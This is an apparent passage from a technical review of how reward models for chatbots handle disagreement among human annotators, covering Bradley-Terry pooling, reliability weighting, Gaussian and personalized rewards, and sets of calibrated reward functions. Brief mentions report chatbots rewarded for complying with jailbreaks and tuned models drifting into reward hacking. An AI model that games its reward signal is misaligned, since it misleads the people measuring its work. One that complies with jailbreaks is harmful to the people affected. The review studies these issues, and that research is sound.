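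Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person's repeated ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as measurement problems such as careless reading, and one as a real preference that hadn't settled.

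All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of what anyone could have a preference about. And someone who uses a rating scale erratically might still choose consistently between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences.

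Annotators were similarly inconsistent in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Two prompts asked in different words for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. For prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Such noise did not average out over many votes in PluriHarms, contrary to the usual defence, because the more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce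 a better reward model.

How annotators choose when they have no preference affects what a reward model learns. If they choose at random, they shrink the reward gap between two responses but don't change which one scores higher. If they tend to pick the longer response, the model will learn to reward length.

### More than one acceptable response

Forced choices can also hide that people would accept either response. For example, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study asked 20 Malaysians to mark chatbot responses as acceptable or not acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged each prompt.

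On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Choosing one winner per prompt would discard the others. The response in third position, for example, had majority support on 73 prompts but won on only 14. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can therefore make annotators appear to share a single preference.

The 79% figure doesn't show that participants agreed about which responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had ticked responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. A more secure finding is that participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, which a forced choice would have hidden.

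Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model wouldn't discard the runner-up entirely, and it would give two equally popular responses equal scores. But annotators can split evenly between two responses that everyone accepts or two that everyone rejects, and the difference between their scores is 0 in either case.

### The case for pooling

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common objective for reward models is still based on Bradley-Terry, and pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit standard models of choice. Developers who pool votes don't need to record who cast each one and can use one reward model for all users.

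Even discarding the minority's votes seems to do little harm to accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on majority votes correctly predicted individual annotators' preferences 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2. Models trained on every vote scored 64.8% and 67.8%.

A deployed chatbot often has to give one answer. If it knows nothing about the user and 60% of people prefer A to B, then A is more likely to please the user, whether the preference is mild or the population is deeply divided.

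Pooling can even produce a compromise. Suppose the divided population also judges a third response, C. The 60% who favour A put C only half a point below A, and the 40% who favour B put it only half a point below B. C would then get about 60% of the votes against A and 71% against B, so the reward model would rank C first. This can happen only if annotators see responses like C.

The argument for a single answer is weaker when the chatbot can find out what the user wants. Many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were about length and format, which a user can specify in a sentence, and a chatbot can ask a question when a prompt is unclear. Refusals are harder, because a developer may need one policy for everybody. A pooled score can help the developer choose the more popular policy, but it doesn't measure how strongly the other 40% object.

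## How can a reward model represent disagreement?

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one score for everybody, so it can only treat disagreement as noise. Researchers have changed it in different ways, depending on what they think causes the disagreement. If some annotators judge badly, the model can give their labels less weight. If people want different things, it can predict a range of scores for each response, learn each person's preferences, or use several reward functions that score responses differently.

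### Unreliable annotators

The simplest change gives each annotator a consistency parameter, β, which multiplies the reward gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

A reward model can give each annotator a parameter, β, that multiplies the difference between two responses' rewards before a logistic function converts it to a probability. If response A's reward is 1 point higher than response B's, an annotator with a β of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. An annotator with a β of 0 chooses at random. GLAD similarly multiplies an annotator's ability by an item's ease.

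A high β also gives an annotator's votes more influence. If someone with a β of 2 chooses A and someone with a β of 0.5 chooses B, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.86 in favour of A. If both had the same β, their votes would cancel out.

Liu and colleagues point out that using a single β means assuming an annotator is equally reliable on every prompt, though a programmer may judge code well and poetry badly. In some later models, β varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

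A more basic problem is that β measures agreement with the shared reward, not consistency. Someone who always prefers the shorter response is perfectly consistent. But if most people prefer longer ones, this person's best-fitting β is negative when a short response is compared with a long one. The model then treats their vote for the short response as evidence that the long one is better. Restricting β to positive values prevents this reversal but leaves the vote with almost no influence. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that use β to decide whom to ask next, which could keep a project from collecting such votes.

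#### Reliability-guided optimisation

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's model to preferences. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has three steps:

1. Estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator, with the labels "A is better", "tie" and "B is better". The annotator's reliability is the average of the matrix's diagonal.
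2. Give each pair its most probable true label, and drop the pair if that label is "tie".
3. Train the chatbot on the remaining pairs, with less weight on those that divided reliable annotators.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. DPO minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, but a response's reward depends on how much more likely the tuned chatbot is to write it than the original chatbot.

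A pair's weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and λ is a constant. If λ is 1 and five annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 4 to 1 split gets 0.64 and a 3 to 2 split gets 0.51. No pair can get less than 0.5, so this part of the method discounts disputed pairs fairly mildly.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and two similar training methods, using two datasets and two chatbots. Adding RGPO raised 32 of the 36 win rates they measured. For example, when they trained Llama 3 8B on MultiPref with DPO, adding RGPO raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%.

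Most of this gain came from relabelling and dropping pairs, which alone raised the win rate to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it to 35.8%. RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, and so dropped many more pairs. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, just removing the pairs on which annotators felt least confident did nearly as well as relabelling (45.2% against 45.4%), but it did worse on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1%).

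The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because that dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity. They found different rating habits at different positions, but the ratings at one position didn't necessarily come from one person. RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 may therefore have had little to do with individual annotators' reliability.

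Reliability weighting works well when annotators disagree through carelessness, but it also discounts disagreement that comes from taste. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements in these same two datasets. Like Dawid and Skene's model, RGPO would give less weight to people who prefer short answers if most others prefer long ones. The lower weight would apply even to their votes on factual errors. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and needn't be objectively correct, but dissenters' votes still lose influence. The benchmarks use automatic judges, so they don't measure whether dissenting annotators like the tuned chatbot.

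### Differences that nobody recorded

Many datasets don't record who cast each vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled votes provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other responses 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages to 70%, so the model ranks B first even though most people prefer A.

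| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, although 60% of people prefer A to B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, and so predicts that 58% of people prefer B.

This happens because the model has only one number per response. At the best fit, each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins must have the highest reward. The proof assumes that votes are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score.

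B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But B wins only because the comparison includes C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The ranking can therefore depend on which responses a project happens to generate.

Annotators can also manipulate the result. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0 and A wins with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

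#### Strong and weak preferences

Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 point, while the rest value it at 20 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points on average, but 80% of users prefer responses without it, so the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

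Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone. A vote from someone who cares a lot looks the same as a vote from someone who barely cares. The ranking is reliable only under special conditions, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response's value. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think a model should always follow the strongest preferences, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

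### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Researchers call this kind of model a *Gaussian reward model*. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

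They tested both on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The hidden context was therefore the task, not a difference between people. To detect it, they calculated r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. In the Gaussian version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for the combined data. The drop shows that some context was missing, though r² doesn't identify what it was.

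The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The version with fixed scores did so in 32% of pairs when they compared average scores, but in only 13% when they compared each response's score at the bottom 1% of its distribution. Harmful but helpful responses had wide distributions, so the second comparison penalised them heavily. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, this version was 66.2% accurate with either the average or the bottom 1% score, two percentage points below the ordinary model. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

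#### Finding the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues built a Gaussian model that also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

Suppose people favour A over B by 0.2 on average. If the standard deviation across people is 0.5, the model predicts that 65% will declare a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 3, the model predicts that 13% will declare a tie, 33% will significantly prefer A and 29% will significantly prefer B.

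Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They scored all the models by AUROC, on which random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC here is the probability that a model ranks a random pair of responses with strongly diverging preferences as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agree.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
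|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Gaussian, choices only | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Gaussian, with ties and strength | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Rating classifier | none | 0.648 | none | 65.9% |

The best model on each dataset beat Bradley-Terry by about 0.16 AUROC, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting annotators' choices. But an AUROC of 0.65 still means that, given one response pair that annotators disagreed on and one that they didn't, the model ranks the two the wrong way round about a third of the time. A developer could use these models to choose pairs for closer inspection, but would still need to check whether annotators disagree on them.

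Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots. They read the 50 prompts with the most divisive responses. For 21 of these prompts, one chatbot had complied and another had refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time.

### Why votes can't fix the mean and spread

A Gaussian model's spread is hard to interpret. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the gap between their mean rewards could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The formula divides the gap by the spread, so multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Fang and colleagues conclude that neither the level nor the scale of the rewards can be identified from pairwise choices.

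A single multiplier for the whole dataset would only change the units of measurement. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier. A larger spread on one prompt than on another therefore needn't mean that people disagree more about it. Many prompts also have only two responses, so the model must estimate a gap and two spreads from a single vote share.

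Zhang and colleagues' thresholds solve part of the problem, because multiplying all the numbers by ten would make the predicted ties almost disappear. With enough annotators, the thresholds make it possible to work out the average and spread of the difference between two responses, but not each response's own spread.

#### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues' remedy adds two yes-or-no labels for each response: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, τ₁, and whether it exceeds a high one, τ₂. If a response's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of exceeding threshold k is

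q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / σ)

Let z_k be the value for which Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1. If 98% put a second response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, z₁ is about 2, so the standard deviation is about 1 and the mean is still 1. People agree more about the second response, and the anchors show this without any comparisons.

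Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from Skywork, an existing reward model, and from two DeepSeek language models that scored each response for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The thresholds divided the responses into a bottom quarter, a middle half and a top quarter.

The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on MultiPref. The last row gives the accuracy of the anchor source alone.

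| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.7% | 57.6% |

Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench, but on PPE-P the anchored model did not beat the Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. With the smaller 1B and larger 8B versions of Llama, the best anchored models did slightly better than Bradley-Terry on PPE-P as well. Anchors also helped on most tests with three other training datasets, and half the anchor labels produced most of the improvement.

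#### Where do the gains come from?

The gains may come from the outside models' judgement rather than from a better estimate of how much people disagree. In the table, the anchored model's accuracy is between soft-label Bradley-Terry's and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on both benchmarks, as we would expect if it had learned a mixture of the two. Skywork alone scored even higher on RewardBench, at 93.1%.

Simple imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored higher on RewardBench than DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself when trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3. It reached 83.8%, also higher than Bradley-Terry (79.4%). But this improvement could occur even if the model's estimate of the spread is wrong, because combining two sources of information about quality can work better than using either one alone.

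The anchors contain no information about human disagreement. Each outside model gives a response one label, so a response that half of people love and half hate could get the same label as one that everybody finds mediocre. Fang and colleagues' proof assumes that the anchor labels and the human votes come from the same distribution of scores. In simulations where this was true, their method recovered both the mean and the spread. On real data, anchors made the estimated means and spreads less correlated, but this doesn't show that the spreads match people's disagreement.

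Human anchors would provide a better test. HelpSteer2 already has ratings of each response from three to five people, which could show roughly how many of them put it above each threshold. Chua and colleagues asked people whether each response was acceptable, which is effectively one threshold, so a second question would supply the other.

When Fang and colleagues tuned their small chatbot, the unanchored Gaussian model soon led to reward hacking, as the majority-vote model had, but training with anchored models remained stable. When they instead picked the best of several responses, ranking by the lower end of the predicted range worked better than ranking by the mean. Another reward model again judged the results, so neither test shows whether the predicted spread represents people's views.

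### A reward for each person

If a developer knows which votes came from the same person, a reward model can learn what that person wants. Liu and colleagues describe one model that multiplies information about the annotator by the features of the response. The same feature, such as length, can then raise the reward for one person and lower it for another, which a consistency parameter can't sensibly do.

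*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that infers a vector, much like an annotator embedding, from a user's earlier choices alone. The reward depends on this vector as well as on the prompt and response. The model also estimates how uncertain the vector is, which is useful when a user has made only a few choices.

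Personal rewards can have very different scales, because choices only give information about the difference between two rewards. If one user's rewards range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, a chatbot trained on both will mostly learn to please the second. Poddar and colleagues therefore bound the rewards by basing them on a classifier that compares pairs of responses.

They tested the method on three simulated robot tasks and two language tasks with conflicting preferences. Zhang and colleagues note that such work has relied on simulated disagreements, in which researchers decide what users disagree about and how often. Real users may differ in less regular ways and may contradict themselves.

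#### When the model ignores the user

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that Poddar and colleagues' model can learn to ignore the user's vector and become a single reward model for all users again. This can happen when each user has made few choices and the rest of the network is powerful enough to fit the data without the vector. Training also penalises vectors that carry a lot of information, so ignoring a vector that barely improves the predictions can lower the training loss.

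To solve this, Kim and Kim invent a second annotator for each real one, with every choice reversed. If Ann prefers short answers, her invented opposite prefers long ones. A model that ignores the vector makes the same predictions for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. Kim and Kim train the model to give such opposites mirrored vectors, and report that this reduces the problem and improves predictions.

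This makes the model use the vector, but it can't supply missing information about a new user. Two choices might be enough to infer that Ann likes short answers, but probably not whether she wants the chatbot to refuse a risky request. Developers also have to decide whether they want personal rewards at all. Liu and colleagues say the central question is which preferences to estimate: the average, a group's, an individual's, or a compromise designed to be robust.

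### Several rewards for a population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents a population with a set of trained reward functions, each given a weight, without identifying anyone in the population. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses A and B, the functions that score A above B have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer A.

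In the earlier example, one function could rank the responses in the order A, B, C with a weight of 0.6, and another could rank them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4. Together they reproduce all three vote shares, including the 60% preference for A over B that a single Bradley-Terry model got wrong.

The functions needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote then splits 50 to 50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but the favourite of half the people in the second. Because both populations produce the same pairwise votes, Halpern and colleagues accept any set of functions that matches the votes. A calibrated set may therefore misrepresent how many people would put each response first.

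#### How many functions are enough?

Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of reward functions can come close to the true share of annotators who prefer each response. We can see why by choosing k annotators at random and using each one's preferences as a reward function. The set is as accurate as a soft label from k people, so five functions would typically miss the true share by up to 22 percentage points and 25 functions by up to 10.

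Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally hard, but developers can build an approximate set by adding one function at a time. They train each new function on the gap between the annotators' votes and the current set's predictions, then readjust all the weights. They can also provably remove functions with extreme preferences without losing much calibration.

On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four reward functions matched the votes better than any single deterministic reward could. Improvement levelled off at about six functions. A deterministic reward always picks one winner, so when annotators split 60 to 40, it has a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16. A Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60% probability and have no error on that pair. The result therefore doesn't show that several reward functions predict votes better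 than Bradley-Terry does.

Several reward functions are more useful for producing different chatbots. A developer could tune one chatbot for each function, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights. In the earlier example, random choice would give people A's style of response 60% of the time and B's 40%, whereas tuning on one reward could produce the same style nearly every time.

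Halpern and colleagues confirmed that their functions ranked responses differently, but they didn't tune separate chatbots or ask people to use them. They also caution against matching the population on sensitive topics, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

### Does keeping disagreement change the chatbot?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect tuned models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender. Each response was rated on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. For a given quality, raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses.

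The researchers used the toxicity ratings to tune seven language models with DPO. They compared five ways to handle disagreement: keeping every rating, taking the majority's rating, averaging the ratings, using only the first person's rating, and using only responses with unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Using the full five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a yes-or-no version of the ratings did.

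Part of the 53% may come from having more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different responses, so keeping every rating could provide about three times as many training examples as using one majority rating per response. Isolating the effect of disagreement would require training both versions on the same number of examples. Lower toxicity also isn't evidence that a chatbot represents its raters' differing views, since each tuned model still responds to everyone in the same way.

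The choice of raters also affected the results. Models tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, tuning on liberals' ratings beat tuning on conservatives' by 5.0 points, and tuning on White raters' ratings beat tuning on Black raters' by 4.7 points. But people within each group also disagreed substantially about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within groups, so a model tuned on one group's ratings still pools differing opinions.
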